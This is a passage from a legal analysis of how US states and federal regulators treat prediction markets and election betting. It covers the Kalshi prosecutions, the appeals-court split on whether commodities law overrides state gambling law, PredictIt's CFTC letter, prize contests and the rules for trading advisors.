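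On July 27, five days before the law was due to take effect, Judge Katherine Menendez blocked it while the lawsuits proceed. She found that the challengers would probably win and that the law would do the companies irreparable harm (Levy, 2026, *Minnesota's first-in-the-nation law banning prediction markets is halted in federal court*). But she did not find that every contract is beyond the state's reach. She thought contracts on Senate races probably qualify as swaps, because the races have clear potential economic consequences, but she doubted that contracts on the winner of the reality show *Love Island USA* do (PYMNTS, *Federal Judge Blocks Minnesota Prediction Market Law From Taking Effect*).

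The judge also left room to narrow the injunction later. If she does, Minnesota is more likely to regain its ban on reality-show contracts than its ban on election contracts. That would be nearly the opposite of the CFTC's 2023 reasoning against Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress. Election trading continued in the meantime. *Election betting is booming as the midterms near* (News From The States, 2026) reports that trading on Minnesota's own Senate race had exceeded $1.8 million on Kalshi by early October.

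### Criminal charges in Arizona and Utah

Arizona and Utah prosecuted Kalshi under existing laws. In March 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, filed 20 criminal counts against Kalshi's exchange and its trading affiliate. Four were for election wagering. According to Gaming Intelligence, they covered the 2028 presidential election, the 2026 elections for governor and secretary of state, and the Republican primary for governor. Other counts concerned bets on sports and on whether Congress would pass the SAVE Act, a voter registration bill.

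Arizona's election statute would support a case against a platform better than Arkansas's, because it covers offering and accepting a bet as well as making one. It also covers bets on the number of votes cast, so a contract on whether a candidate wins by five points would be no safer legally than one on who wins.

A federal judge blocked the prosecution, ruling that only the CFTC regulates these markets. In August the Ninth Circuit appeals court, which covers Arizona, decided that Nevada could enforce its sports-betting laws against Kalshi. That decision undercuts the judge's ruling on the sports counts. It doesn't revive the election counts, because the appeals court sent the question of election contracts back to the trial court (Duda, 2026, *Ninth Circuit backs state regulation for online prediction market sports wagers*).

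Utah's case began when an agent of the attorney general placed 12 bets totaling $114 on Kalshi over two weeks, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah files 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its founders* (2026). On October 28 the state charged the company and its founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, with 13 counts of illegal gambling and one of profiting from illegal activity. The charges were felonies, whereas Arizona's were misdemeanors. Kalshi called them a "crazy overreach", according to ABC News' *Kalshi, founders charged, escalating fight over who can regulate prediction markets* (2026). The company was in a weaker position than in Arizona because a federal judge had refused in August to stop Utah from enforcing its gambling laws.

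Kalshi then agreed to block users in Utah. On November 23 the state asked the court to dismiss all 14 charges without prejudice, which means it can refile them if Kalshi returns. Seven companies, including Kalshi, have agreed to leave, according to Utah Policy's *Utah moves to dismiss Kalshi criminal case after company blocks Utah users* (2026).

*Utah levels criminal charges against Kalshi and some of its executives* (Winslow, 2026) reported that the charges were about bets on athletic events. Utah never had to use its separate law on election betting, but Kalshi's block covers the whole platform, so Utahns lost its election markets too. Another state with a strong case on sports could get the same result without winning a case on elections.

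### Licences and taxes

Some legislators would rather license the markets than ban them. Johnson (2026), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, describes a Pennsylvania bill that would put them under the state's gaming regulator, with a $1 million annual licence fee, a tax on revenue and a self-exclusion system for customers. An Illinois bill would charge a $1 million fee and take 50% of adjusted receipts from Illinois trading. It would forbid sports contracts but could allow election contracts. A New Jersey bill would instead license sports contracts and ban election contracts. The Illinois bill would keep prediction markets from competing with sportsbooks, while the New Jersey bill would put sports markets under the rules that the state's casinos and sportsbooks already follow.

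New York also had prediction-market legislation pending in June. The state constitution prohibits gambling except in listed forms such as the state lottery, horse racing and casinos. If election contracts are gambling, the legislature probably needs a constitutional amendment to license and tax them, and customers would still lose their vote. If they are not, the state has little basis for applying its gambling laws to them. New York has so far treated sports contracts as gambling. In July a federal court refused to stop its gaming commission from enforcing gambling law against Kalshi's sports contracts, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets* (2026).

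### Why states bar election bets

The oldest reason for restricting bets on elections is that a bet can disguise a bribe. In *Allen v Hearn* (1785), an English court refused to enforce a bet between two voters on a parliamentary election, partly for this reason. Suppose a candidate's agent bets a voter $100 to $1 that the candidate will lose. The voter collects $100 if the candidate wins, and so has a good reason to help the candidate.

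A campaign's agent can't bribe voters by betting against them on an exchange that matches strangers, because the agent can't choose who takes the other side. A campaign could still give voters contracts that pay out if its candidate wins, but that is vote-buying, which is already a crime. It would be easiest on Polymarket's international site, where contracts are tokens that holders can send to each other.

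A bettor might also bribe voters to win a bet. In a House race with a 2,000-vote margin, switching 1,001 votes at $50 each would cost about $50,000. Most congressional markets held under $10,000 in August, so the bettor couldn't win the money back. In a town election with a 20-vote margin, switching 11 votes would cost only $550. The bribery argument is therefore strongest for small local races, and it supports keeping those races off the exchanges more than banning all election betting.

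Public trust is a better reason to restrict some people's bets than to restrict everyone's. Voters have grounds to worry if the person counting their ballots has bet $500 on the result, and the Indiana and West Virginia laws address that directly. Bets by ordinary voters are harder to object to on these grounds, since an importer facing new tariffs or a teacher whose pension depends on the next governor may already have far more at stake than most traders do. A more troubling possibility is that people who lose money on a close race will be more likely to believe it was stolen, which is plausible, but states have offered little evidence for it.

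Minnesota's list of risks also includes addiction and underage gambling (Baker 2026, *Can You Bet on It?*). These are serious concerns about prediction markets in general, but elections are a small part of the business, and most election contracts take months to settle. If only election contracts were banned, compulsive gamblers could still bet on sports. Age limits, deposit limits and self-exclusion would apply to both election and sports betting. A ban has some justification, though, because customers can buy and sell an election contract many times before the vote, and the app that sells it also offers bets on the day's games.

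The companies' main practical objection is that bans push customers to foreign sites with less supervision, as a Kalshi spokeswoman argued about Minnesota's ban in Michigan Public's *Minnesota becomes first state to ban prediction markets* (2026). Americans' use of Polymarket while it was barred from serving them supports her argument. Still, a ban can reduce betting without stopping everyone, and Utah got seven companies to leave within weeks.

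### Great Britain and Romania

In Great Britain, betting on elections is legal and common. Bookmakers licensed by the Gambling Commission, the national regulator, take bets on general elections, party leadership contests and American presidential races. The Gambling Act 2005 defines betting to include a bet on the likelihood of anything occurring or not occurring, so it covers elections whether or not they depend on chance. Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against one another much as they do on Kalshi, operates under a gambling licence. Licensed firms must report suspicious bets to the Commission, which helps it catch insiders. US states that ban election betting don't have this way of catching them.

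Romania also treats prediction markets as gambling. In October 2025, after heavy trading on the country's elections, its national gambling office blacklisted Polymarket, which had no Romanian licence. Internet providers must block sites on the blacklist. The office reasoned that customers who stake money against one another on a future event are gambling, whether they pay in Romanian lei or crypto.

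## Whether federal commodities law overrides state gambling law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law preempts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it. If the Commodity Exchange Act preempts state gambling law on registered exchanges, states can't enforce their election-betting bans against Kalshi, however clearly those bans are worded.

Four federal appeals courts ruled in 2026 on whether federal commodities law overrides state gambling law. Kalshi won in the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, and lost in the Ninth, Sixth and Fourth. Each court's rulings bind the federal trial judges in its own group of states, so the law now differs by region. All four cases were about sports, and no appeals court has decided whether a state can ban election contracts on a registered exchange.

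### The swap definition and exclusive jurisdiction

The Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps that trade on designated contract markets. In ordinary financial usage a swap is an exchange of payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a floating one. Congress wrote a much broader definition with six parts, and Kalshi relies on one of them. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The contract's payment depends on whether an event happens, or on the extent to which it happens.
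2. The event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".
3. A contract that meets both conditions is a swap.
4. The CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over swaps on a designated contract market, and Kalshi is one.
5. Exclusive jurisdiction shuts out state regulators as well as other federal agencies.

Federal law can displace state law in three ways. Express preemption applies when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated an area so thoroughly that it has left no room for state rules. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, if the CFTC required every exchange to serve customers in all 50 states and Nevada forbade Kalshi to serve Nevadans, Kalshi could not obey both.

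The Act lets states apply their own laws to trades outside registered exchanges, so none of this helps Polymarket's international site.

### The four rulings

The two sides of the dispute are clearest in the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), which Kalshi won, and the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), which it lost.

| Court | Date in 2026 | Result | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
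| Third Circuit | April 6 | 2–1 for Kalshi, against New Jersey | Sports contracts are swaps, and both field and conflict preemption apply |
| Ninth Circuit | August 28 | 3–0 for Nevada | Sports contracts probably aren't swaps, so federal law doesn't displace state gambling law |
| Sixth Circuit | September | For Ohio and Tennessee | Kalshi's preemption arguments fail |
| Fourth Circuit | November 17 | 2–1 for Maryland | No majority reasoning |

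These courts were reviewing preliminary injunctions, which apply while a lawsuit proceeds, so none of the rulings is a final judgment. The Third Circuit requires a company to show only a "reasonable chance" of winning, which can be less than an even chance, while the Ninth Circuit requires it to show that it is likely to win. This difference explains little of the disagreement, because the Third Circuit majority held outright that preemption applies, which was more than its standard required.

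### Are sports contracts swaps?

Judge Porter, writing for the Third Circuit majority, found that the result of a game "can be" associated with economic consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks, franchises and local communities. New Jersey wanted a stricter test, requiring the result to be joined or connected to some financial instrument or measure. Porter replied that Congress had not written that requirement into the law.

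Judge Nelson, writing for the Ninth Circuit, accepted that dictionary definitions gave Kalshi's reading some appeal, but pointed out that people don't ordinarily call the Dodgers winning the World Series an "event". The trial judge, Andrew Gordon, had made a sharper distinction, treating the Super Bowl as an event and a team's victory in it as only an outcome. Nelson leaned towards that view but said that the words "event" and "occurrence" alone didn't settle the case.

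He relied more on the consequences. He held that an event must be inherently associated with an economic consequence, and that it isn't enough that somebody may gain or lose further down the line. Judge Lee agreed and gave the example of a New York Mets loss. Fans may drink more beer afterwards, but a business wouldn't expect to write a swap on one game in a 162-game season.

Nelson also thought it implausible that Congress had given the CFTC authority over sports betting in a Wall Street reform bill without mentioning it. Congress had repeatedly legislated on gambling and had mostly left it to the states. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024, and courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a market that large.

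The best argument against Kalshi's definition is that it seems to make bets placed elsewhere illegal. The Act forbids ordinary people to enter into a swap except on a designated contract market. If a contract on the Raiders winning by more than 7.5 points is a swap on Kalshi, then the same bet at Caesars Sportsbook seems to be an illegal swap. Judge Roth, dissenting in the Third Circuit, made the same point about a bet on a neighbourhood ping-pong match.

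Porter answered that Congress let the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) "further define" swaps, so the agencies could exclude such far-fetched cases. Nelson replied that if a later rule is needed to remove bingo from the definition, Congress must have put bingo in it.

The agencies excluded certain consumer transactions in 2012, which might protect people who bet at Caesars. But the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement* argues that this exclusion covers bets made for entertainment, which include most of what Kalshi lists. It is hard to see how an exclusion based on why people bet could cover Caesars customers but not Kalshi customers making the same bet.

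### Does exclusive jurisdiction shut out the states?

Kalshi lost in the Ninth Circuit only because its sports contracts probably aren't swaps. The court agreed with Kalshi that a state can't regulate a swap that trades on a registered exchange. Nelson held that the CFTC's "exclusive" jurisdiction excludes everyone else, including the states. The same section of the Act preserves state authority "except as hereinabove provided", and that phrase would be pointless if the grant to the CFTC took nothing from the states.

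Ohio disputes even this. In July its solicitor general, Mathura Sridharan, told the Sixth Circuit that "exclusive jurisdiction" was "a really weird way to say preemption", according to the gambling news site InGame. She argued that the phrase divides work among federal agencies, and that Congress used much plainer words elsewhere in the Act when it wanted to displace state gaming law. Nelson responded the following month that Congress doesn't need to use any particular words.

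The Sixth Circuit reviewed two conflicting decisions. In February a federal judge in Tennessee had blocked the state from enforcing its gambling law against Kalshi, and in March a judge in Ohio had refused to do the same. In April the appeals court declined to protect Kalshi from Ohio's enforcement during the appeal, calling the preemption arguments "largely in equipoise (if not favoring Ohio)", according to Law360. It ruled for both states in September. ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face Appeals Court Split* (2026) described the result as leaving state gambling laws and federal oversight in conflict across the country.

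Roth would have ruled for New Jersey whether or not the contracts are swaps. She started from the presumption that Congress doesn't displace traditional state powers, such as the regulation of gambling, unless it makes that purpose clear. She also thought the Act's clauses preserving state authority showed that Congress had not taken over the whole field. Porter said that, for trading on registered exchanges, those clauses preserve only ordinary lawsuits over matters such as fraud.

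Much depends on how a court defines the field. Porter defined it as trading on designated contract markets, which Congress has regulated closely. Roth saw that trading as part of a larger field that overlaps with gambling, which the states have regulated for much longer. Kalshi's business fits both definitions, and the Act doesn't specify which one a court should use.

In the Fourth Circuit, Judge Gregory took a position close to Roth's. Halvorsen (2026), in *Fourth Circuit backs Maryland against Kalshi in markets case*, reported that Gregory assumed for the sake of argument that the contracts were swaps, but still found that federal law doesn't clearly displace Maryland's power over sports gambling. He concluded that the state has "concurrent authority" until "Congress and the CFTC are clear". The court's joint opinion was a single sentence affirming the trial judge. The three judges each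 gave a different answer on whether the contracts are swaps, so a Virginia trial judge ruling on an election contract will have a result about sports but no majority reasoning to apply.

### Geographic blocking

Kalshi also argued that it could not obey both state and federal law, because the CFTC requires exchanges to give traders "impartial access" to their markets. Nelson pointed out that licensed gambling firms in Nevada already block customers by location, and that there was no evidence the CFTC would punish an exchange for doing the same. Roth thought the access rule bans discriminatory membership terms, such as wealth requirements, but doesn't require an exchange to offer every contract in every state.

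The evidence has since moved in Kalshi's favour. In November The Defiant reported that the CFTC was pressing the exchanges it regulates to ease geographic restrictions. If the agency ordered them to do so, an exchange would risk federal penalties for blocking Nevadans and state penalties for serving them. The states could still reply that an agency can't create a conflict over contracts outside its jurisdiction, so the case would again depend on the definition of a swap.

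### Kalshi's 2024 brief

Kalshi's earlier lawsuit over election contracts hurt its sports case. In 2024 its lawyers defended those contracts by contrasting them with sports contracts, the "classic example" of gaming. They told the appeals court in Washington that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets". Nelson quoted the brief and wrote "We agree." He applied Regulation 40.11, whose 2011 wording bars exchanges from listing contracts that involve gaming. On this view Kalshi had no right under federal law to list the sports contracts, so it could hardly use federal law to protect them from Nevada.

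The same passage of the brief helps Kalshi on elections, because the Ninth Circuit has now endorsed its definition of gaming as playing games. However, the regulation also bars contracts that relate to activity unlawful under state law, and Nevada prohibits betting on elections. A judge who read the regulation as strictly as Nelson did could therefore hold that it bars election contracts, though in 2024 Judge Cobb rejected a similar argument under the Special Rule.

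The CFTC's December rule will remove this part of the reasoning when it takes effect, because exchanges will then be allowed to list sports contracts unless the CFTC bans them. Lee had said that the Special Rule made him hesitate because Congress wrote that the CFTC "may" ban gaming contracts, implying that some could be lawful swaps. He left the question open because the existing regulation settled the matter. The court's narrower definition of a swap doesn't depend on the regulation, so Nevada would probably still win on sports.

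### What the rulings imply for election contracts

An election contract meets the swap definition more easily than a sports contract, because elections have larger and more direct economic effects. The table applies three readings of the definition to five contracts. The first two readings come from the Third and Ninth Circuits, and the third is Judge Gordon's distinction between an event and its outcome.

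| Contract pays if... | Consequences possible (Third Circuit) | Consequences inherent (Ninth Circuit) | Event, not outcome (Judge Gordon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A wins the presidency | Swap | Probably a swap | Not a swap |
| A wins a House seat that can't affect the majority | Swap | Doubtful | Not a swap |
| A wins by more than five points | Probably a swap | Probably not | Doubtful |
| A town approves a $40 million school bond | Swap | Probably a swap | Doubtful |
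| A becomes town clerk | Probably a swap | Not a swap | Not a swap |

Under the Third Circuit's test, the argument for preemption is easy to make for a national race. A senator votes on taxes, tariffs and military spending, so a Senate race affects the finances of many more people than a football game does. But the test has no obvious limit. A town clerk's election also has a "potential" economic consequence, because the clerk earns a salary and may buy office equipment. Taken literally, the ruling would stop New Jersey from banning a contract on that election, even though it is the kind of race in which a bettor could profit by buying a few votes. Only the CFTC or the SEC could then keep such a contract off the exchanges.

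Preemption might not block every state penalty for betting on elections. Porter held that the Act displaces state laws that "directly interfere" with swaps on registered exchanges. Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, denies the vote to people who bet on an election. That law governs who may vote and leaves the exchange free to operate, so a Delaware resident could have a federal right to buy an election contract and still be barred from voting because she bought it.

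The Ninth Circuit's test depends on how closely an event's result is tied to its financial consequences. For the presidency, the best evidence of a close tie is that share and bond prices often move on election night, before the winner has done anything. Opponents could answer that traders are only guessing at later policies, so the consequences are as indirect as a game's effect on a team's advertising revenue. That argument is weaker for elections than for sports, because choosing who will set taxes and tariffs is part of an election's purpose, while a sponsor's income is incidental to a football game.

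A contract on a single House seat is harder to classify. If one party leads by 40 seats, one more or fewer changes little, and the race starts to look like Lee's Mets game. If the majority depends on the seat, the same contract has national consequences. An exchange may not know which situation applies when it lists the contract, and the situation may change before the vote. The word "potential" in the definition favours judging the contract by what could happen when it opens.

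What voters are deciding matters more than the size of the race. A school-bond measure in a small town is a decision to borrow money, so its economic consequence is as direct as any in the table. The case for a contract on the winning margin in a presidential race is weaker, because the economic effects come from who wins and usually don't change if the margin is six points rather than four. Kalshi could reply that the definition covers the "extent" of an occurrence, and a margin is an extent. But the margin must still have an economic consequence, and Kalshi would struggle to show that it does.

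If courts adopted Gordon's reading, the economic stakes would not matter, because the election would be the event and A's victory only its outcome. But an exchange could rewrite the contract to pay if A takes the oath of office in January, which is plainly an event. The economic stakes would be the same, so it would be odd if only the second version were a swap. An exchange could get around the distinction in sports too, by offering a contract on whether a team's captain lifts the trophy.

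Nelson's arguments from context also carry less weight for elections. The three federal gambling statutes he named are mainly about sports, tribal gaming and interstate wagers. Pew counted $2.69 billion in trading on the 2026 elections, less than 2% of what Americans bet on sports in 2024, so it is harder to argue that Congress would have had to speak clearly about election trading. However, some states banned election betting in the nineteenth century, and states run the elections. In the Tennessee case, Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that preemption would threaten election integrity.

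If a contract on a Senate race is a swap, then two friends who bet $20 on the race outside an exchange seem to have entered an illegal swap. An exclusion for bets made for fun would protect the friends, but it might also cover many people who trade election contracts on Kalshi.

Showing that an election contract is a swap would not be enough for Gregory or Roth, because both would let states regulate some swaps. Roth's reasons fit elections less well than sports, because she relied partly on the regulation's ban on gaming contracts and on Senator Lincoln's examples, which were all sporting events. Gregory was waiting for clarity from both Congress and the CFTC. The CFTC has now classified elections as something other than gaming, but Congress has not acted.

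The first answer may come from Nevada. The Ninth Circuit sent the election contracts back to Judge Gordon because he had not yet considered whether they are swaps. If he finds that they are, Nevada will have to allow them on Kalshi, even though people cannot bet on elections at the state's casinos. Nevada would still ban Kalshi's sports contracts while letting casinos take bets on football.

### The CFTC's suits and its October rules

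The CFTC is now suing states itself instead of leaving the argument to the exchanges. Besides Minnesota, it sued Arizona alongside the Justice Department, and on May 5 it won the federal government's first injunction in the dispute, according to Law360. The Defiant also reported that the CFTC sued Louisiana over the state's shutdown of prediction markets.

When the federal government sues a state itself, it avoids one weakness in Kalshi's cases. Nelson described much of Kalshi's claimed harm as self-inflicted, since the company had expanded its sports business knowing that state law might forbid it. The government can instead argue that the state is intruding on federal authority. But it still has to show that the contracts are swaps, because otherwise the CFTC has no exclusive jurisdiction over them.

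In October the agency issued a rule and a further proposal on what counts as a swap. After *Loper Bright*, judges need not defer to the agency, and Nelson didn't. But Congress expressly authorised the CFTC and the SEC to "further define" the term, and judges generally give more weight to rules made under that kind of authority.

The agencies can use that power to clarify what Congress wrote, but the word "further" doesn't let them bring in contracts that the statute leaves out. Congress also gave the task to both agencies, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog article argues that the CFTC should not revisit the exclusion for consumer transactions without the SEC, since the two agencies wrote it together. A new definition would help Kalshi most with judges who think the statute is unclear, but it would not persuade a judge who thinks, as Roth does, that states can regulate these contracts even if they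 are swaps.

### New Jersey's petition to the Supreme Court

New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision, in case No. 26-299. The petition was still pending on November 19, according to Halvorsen. At least four of the nine justices must vote to hear it. The split among the appeals courts makes review more likely, according to the Reuters report *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market* (Raymond, 2026). Kalshi said the Maryland decision showed there was "no unified coherent legal argument against prediction markets". The opinions do disagree, but Maryland needed only one of the arguments to be right.

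The case is about sports, so a ruling for New Jersey could have opposite effects on election contracts, depending on the Court's reasoning. If the justices held that a game's economic consequences are too remote for sports contracts to count as swaps, contracts on the presidency and control of Congress would probably remain swaps, and states would regain power mainly over minor races. If they held that the Act does not override state gambling law even for swaps, states could enforce their election-betting bans against every registered exchange, including for presidential contracts. A ruling for Kalshi on the Third Circuit's reasoning would protect nearly all election contracts on those exchanges and leave small local races to the CFTC.

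## Research markets, prize contests and published forecasts

Preemption helps only exchanges registered with the CFTC, and some election forecasters never register. A university running a market can rely on a letter from CFTC staff, a contest organizer on charging no entry fee, and a publisher of probabilities on the First Amendment. A small change in the facts can remove any of these protections.

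### The Iowa Electronic Markets

In December 1991 George Neumann, an economist at the University of Iowa, asked the CFTC whether the university's election market needed the agency's approval. He and his colleagues had run nine small markets, on elections from Illinois to Turkey, to see whether traders predict results better than polls. They wanted to accept traders from across the country for the 1992 presidential race.

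CFTC staff replied with a no-action letter that relied on the facts Neumann had given. Four professors would run the market without pay, commissions or advertising. Fewer than 1,000 people would trade, mostly students and faculty, and nobody could put in more than $500. Most put in $25 or less. Staff issued a second letter in 1993 without asserting jurisdiction, according to the CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts*. Iowa therefore never got a ruling that its contracts were legal, or even that the CFTC had authority over them.

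On its face, a no-action letter is much weaker than a licence. The commissioners can act despite the staff's promise, and a change in the facts can void it. The letter also does not cover state law. Iowa's attorney general had cleared the earlier markets under Iowa law, but CFTC staff told Neumann to check the other states himself. Without federal preemption, a student in Arkansas could in principle face charges over a $10 trade.

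### PredictIt and Clarke v. CFTC

PredictIt opened in 2014 under a similar letter to Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand. The university asked for looser limits than Iowa's, arguing that one trader can skew the price in a thin market. It justified the higher limit on stakes by pointing to inflation, since $500 in 1992 bought about as much as $845 in 2014.

| | Iowa | PredictIt, 2014 | PredictIt, since 2025 |
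|---|---|---|---|
| Most one person can stake on a contract | $500 | $850 | $3,500, rising with the federal campaign contribution limit |
| Traders | 2,000 per election | 5,000 per contract | No limit |
| Most that all traders together can stake on a contract | $1 million | $4.25 million | No limit |
| Who runs it | Unpaid faculty | Unpaid professors and an administrator | A nonprofit, which can pay its board and hire a company |

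In the CFTC's 2014 letter, staff distinguished PredictIt from Nadex, whose election contracts the agency had banned in 2012. They reasoned that the university running PredictIt had never claimed its contracts were useful for hedging, that it was a nonprofit, and that the stakes were too small to threaten an election. An academic market could therefore list contracts that a commercial exchange could not.

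On August 4, 2022, staff withdrew the letter. The CFTC's 2022 explanation was one sentence, which accused the university of not complying with the terms, and staff told PredictIt to close every contract by the following February. The reasons came in the CFTC's 2023 letter:

- Aristotle, a for-profit company that was only supposed to check traders' ages and identities, was running the market.
- Aristotle was paying a subsidiary of the university.
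- PredictIt was taking 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, which looked like more than its basic costs.
- It had listed contracts far outside the agreed subjects, including how many tweets Donald Trump would post in a week.

These complaints had some merit. A trader who bought 100 contracts at 62 cents, won and withdrew the full payout would have paid $8.61 in fees on a $38 profit. The 2014 letter covered contracts on presidential races, vice-presidential nominees, control of Congress and interest rates, but not on tweets.

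Traders, academics and Aristotle, but not the university, sued, and in July 2023 the Fifth Circuit ordered an injunction to keep the market open. The CFTC argued that a staff letter is only an informal view about enforcement, so nobody can challenge its withdrawal in court. But in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Judge Duncan (2023) concluded that the letter was a licence under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies make decisions. The Act defines a licence to include any "form of permission". The university had asked for permission before spending money on a market, staff had given it, and the CFTC's own regulations let the recipient rely on such letters.

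An agency that revokes a licence has to give reasons, and the 2022 letter revoking PredictIt's licence gave almost none. The agency's staff could not fix this by supplying reasons seven months later, after oral argument and in breach of a temporary injunction. They had also given the university no chance to correct the alleged violations. The court never decided whether PredictIt had broken the licence's terms.

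The ruling offers only fragile protection to other research markets. Judge Ho, who supplied the second vote, conceded that the plaintiffs' theory conflicts with decisions in other circuits and found only that the question was close enough for a preliminary injunction. Judge Graves dissented because he thought the letter did not determine anyone's legal rights. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* points out that many agencies issue such letters, and that a withdrawal by the full commission, with reasons, would probably fare better in court. The CFTC warned that staff will write fewer letters if they must defend every withdrawal in court. That seems right, and it would hurt universities that request letters in the future.

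The parties settled in July 2025. The CFTC let the university hand PredictIt to a US nonprofit that has a board of academics and can hire Aristotle to run the market day to day. Staff also dropped the cap on the number of traders and widened the list of subjects to most political events, though not war, terrorism or assassination. A week later the district court entered final judgment, which bars the CFTC from closing the market over its current structure, according to PredictIt (2025). Without a cap on traders, nothing limits the market's total size, though staff reasoned that the limit on each person's stake would keep it small.

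In September 2025 Aristotle also won licences for an exchange and a clearinghouse (Bloomberg Law, *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange*, 2025). It could have used them to make PredictIt a competitor of Kalshi, but it sold the licensed businesses to the fantasy sports company Underdog and kept PredictIt (Bloomberg Law, *Fantasy Sports Firm Underdog Acquires Derivatives Exchange*, 2026). PredictIt therefore still depends on its letter and lacks the preemption argument that Underdog's exchange can make.

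### Prize contests and play money

A contest escapes most states' gambling laws if it lacks any one of payment, chance or a prize. Payment is the easiest to remove. If a news site invites readers to call all 35 of the 2026 Senate races and promises $5,000 for the best entry, nobody stakes anything, so the contest is a giveaway even if the winner was just lucky. If only paying subscribers can enter, part of the subscription may look like an entry fee. Promoters usually offer a free way to enter, which helps only if free entrants have the same chance of winning as subscribers.

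If the site charges $10, attracts 1,000 entrants and splits most of the pot among the winners, the contest involves both payment and a prize, so its legality depends on the role of chance. If 30 of the races are safe and five are coin flips, about one in 32 careful entrants will get everything right, and about 31 people will tie for first place by luck. A contest that scored probability forecasts across several hundred races would reward skill far more and have a better defence in a state with a predominance test. Both versions carry legal risk in New York, where skill may not be a defence.

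The source of the prize matters too. In *Humphrey v. Viacom* (2007), a federal judge in New Jersey held that entry fees for fantasy sports leagues were not bets, partly because the operators had guaranteed fixed prizes regardless of how many people entered. A site that promises $5,000 in advance could rely on that reasoning, but one that divides the entry fees among the winners could not.

Play-money markets such as Manifold remove the prize. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, a 2006 federal law aimed mainly at payments to gambling sites, excludes contests in which players risk only free points that they can spend only on more play. This exclusion fits a pure play-money election market well. It no longer fits if the site sells points, and more clearly if it buys them back. If 100 tokens redeem for $1, a Yes contract that pays 100 tokens is an event contract that pays $1, and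 the site faces the same charge as Polymarket did in 2022.

Some sites sell coins for amusement and, with each purchase, give away a second kind that can be redeemed for cash. They argue that nobody paid for the second kind. California and several other states banned online casinos that use this model in 2025. Tokens that can't be redeemed can also create legal risk. In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a casino app's virtual chips were things of value under Washington law because players needed them to keep playing. A market that sold play money to customers who had run out would have the same problem in Washington.

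A forecasting tournament that is free to enter and pays for accuracy, as some on Metaculus do, is the safest of these designs. The site might use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A 62% forecast that candidate A will win scores 0.144 if she wins and 0.384 if she loses. An entrant who believes 62% gets the best score on average by saying 62%, so the prize rewards honest estimates over bold ones. Because entry is free, the sponsor doesn't need to prove that the contest is one of skill. It would need to if it took a $20 deposit from each entrant and refunded only those who beat the average, because the deposit would then be a stake. A developer who enters an AI forecaster may spend more than $20 on computing, but that money goes to a cloud provider and buys no share of the prize.

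### Trading advisors and publishers

A person who prints "62%" on a website takes no stake and matches no orders, so exchange regulation and gambling law have little hold on her. The Commodity Exchange Act also regulates people who sell trading advice, whom it calls commodity trading advisors. The definition has three parts:

1. The person acts for compensation or profit.
2. She is in the business of advising others, directly or through publications or electronic media.
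3. The advice concerns the value of certain contracts, or whether to trade them. Congress added swaps to the list in 2010.

Election forecasts fit the third part unusually well. Anyone who puts A's chance of winning at 62% has also valued a $1 contract on A at 62 cents, whereas a meteorologist who predicts a drought hasn't named a price for wheat. If event contracts are swaps, as the CFTC claims, people who sell tips on Kalshi's markets are potential trading advisors. Under the Ninth Circuit's narrower definition, a seller of football tips probably isn't a trading advisor.

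The Act excludes publishers of material of "general and regular dissemination", but only if the advice is "solely incidental" to their business. The exclusion covers a newspaper with a weekly column on election odds but not a newsletter that only recommends trades, whose author has to rely on the First Amendment.

The plaintiffs in *Taucher v. Born* (1999) sold newsletters, manuals and software that recommended futures trades. They met the legal definition of a commodity trading advisor, and the exclusion for publishers didn't apply because advice was their main business. Registration would have required a $100 annual fee, ethics training and inspection of their books, and continuing to sell their products without it was a felony. Judge Urbina held that the CFTC couldn't make them register, because that would be licensing speech rather than a profession.

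Urbina took the dividing line from Justice White's concurrence in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about a stock newsletter. Under White's test, a professional personally takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment in light of that client's needs. The plaintiffs before Urbina gave every customer identical advice, never spoke to them individually and never traded for them. He contrasted them with AVCO, which a New York federal court had treated as an advisor. AVCO also sold recommendations, but its customers could phone for more advice and use brokers it had authorised to trade for them. Urbina answered the CFTC's worry about bad advice with Justice Jackson's line that "every person must be his own watchman for truth".

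The CFTC's *Exemption From Registration as a Commodity Trading Advisor* (2000) then freed advisors from registration if they neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor advice to particular clients. The exemption doesn't excuse fraud. The Fifth Circuit upheld fraud findings against R&W Technical Services, a seller of trading software, and the Justice Department repeated in a brief in that case that the publisher exclusion covers only incidental advice.

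The Supreme Court has since made White's line less secure by declining, in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. Even personal advisors now have an argument against licensing. But the Court still allows rules on professional conduct that incidentally affect speech, and managing a client's money is plainly conduct.

The right to print a market's price is also narrower than a right to have that market stay open. In the *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2025) in the PredictIt case, the Washington Free Beacon, a news site, argued that closing PredictIt would violate press freedom by cutting off information that reporters use. No court appears to have ruled on this argument. If it were right, the press could object to the closure of almost any exchange.

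### Three AI forecasters

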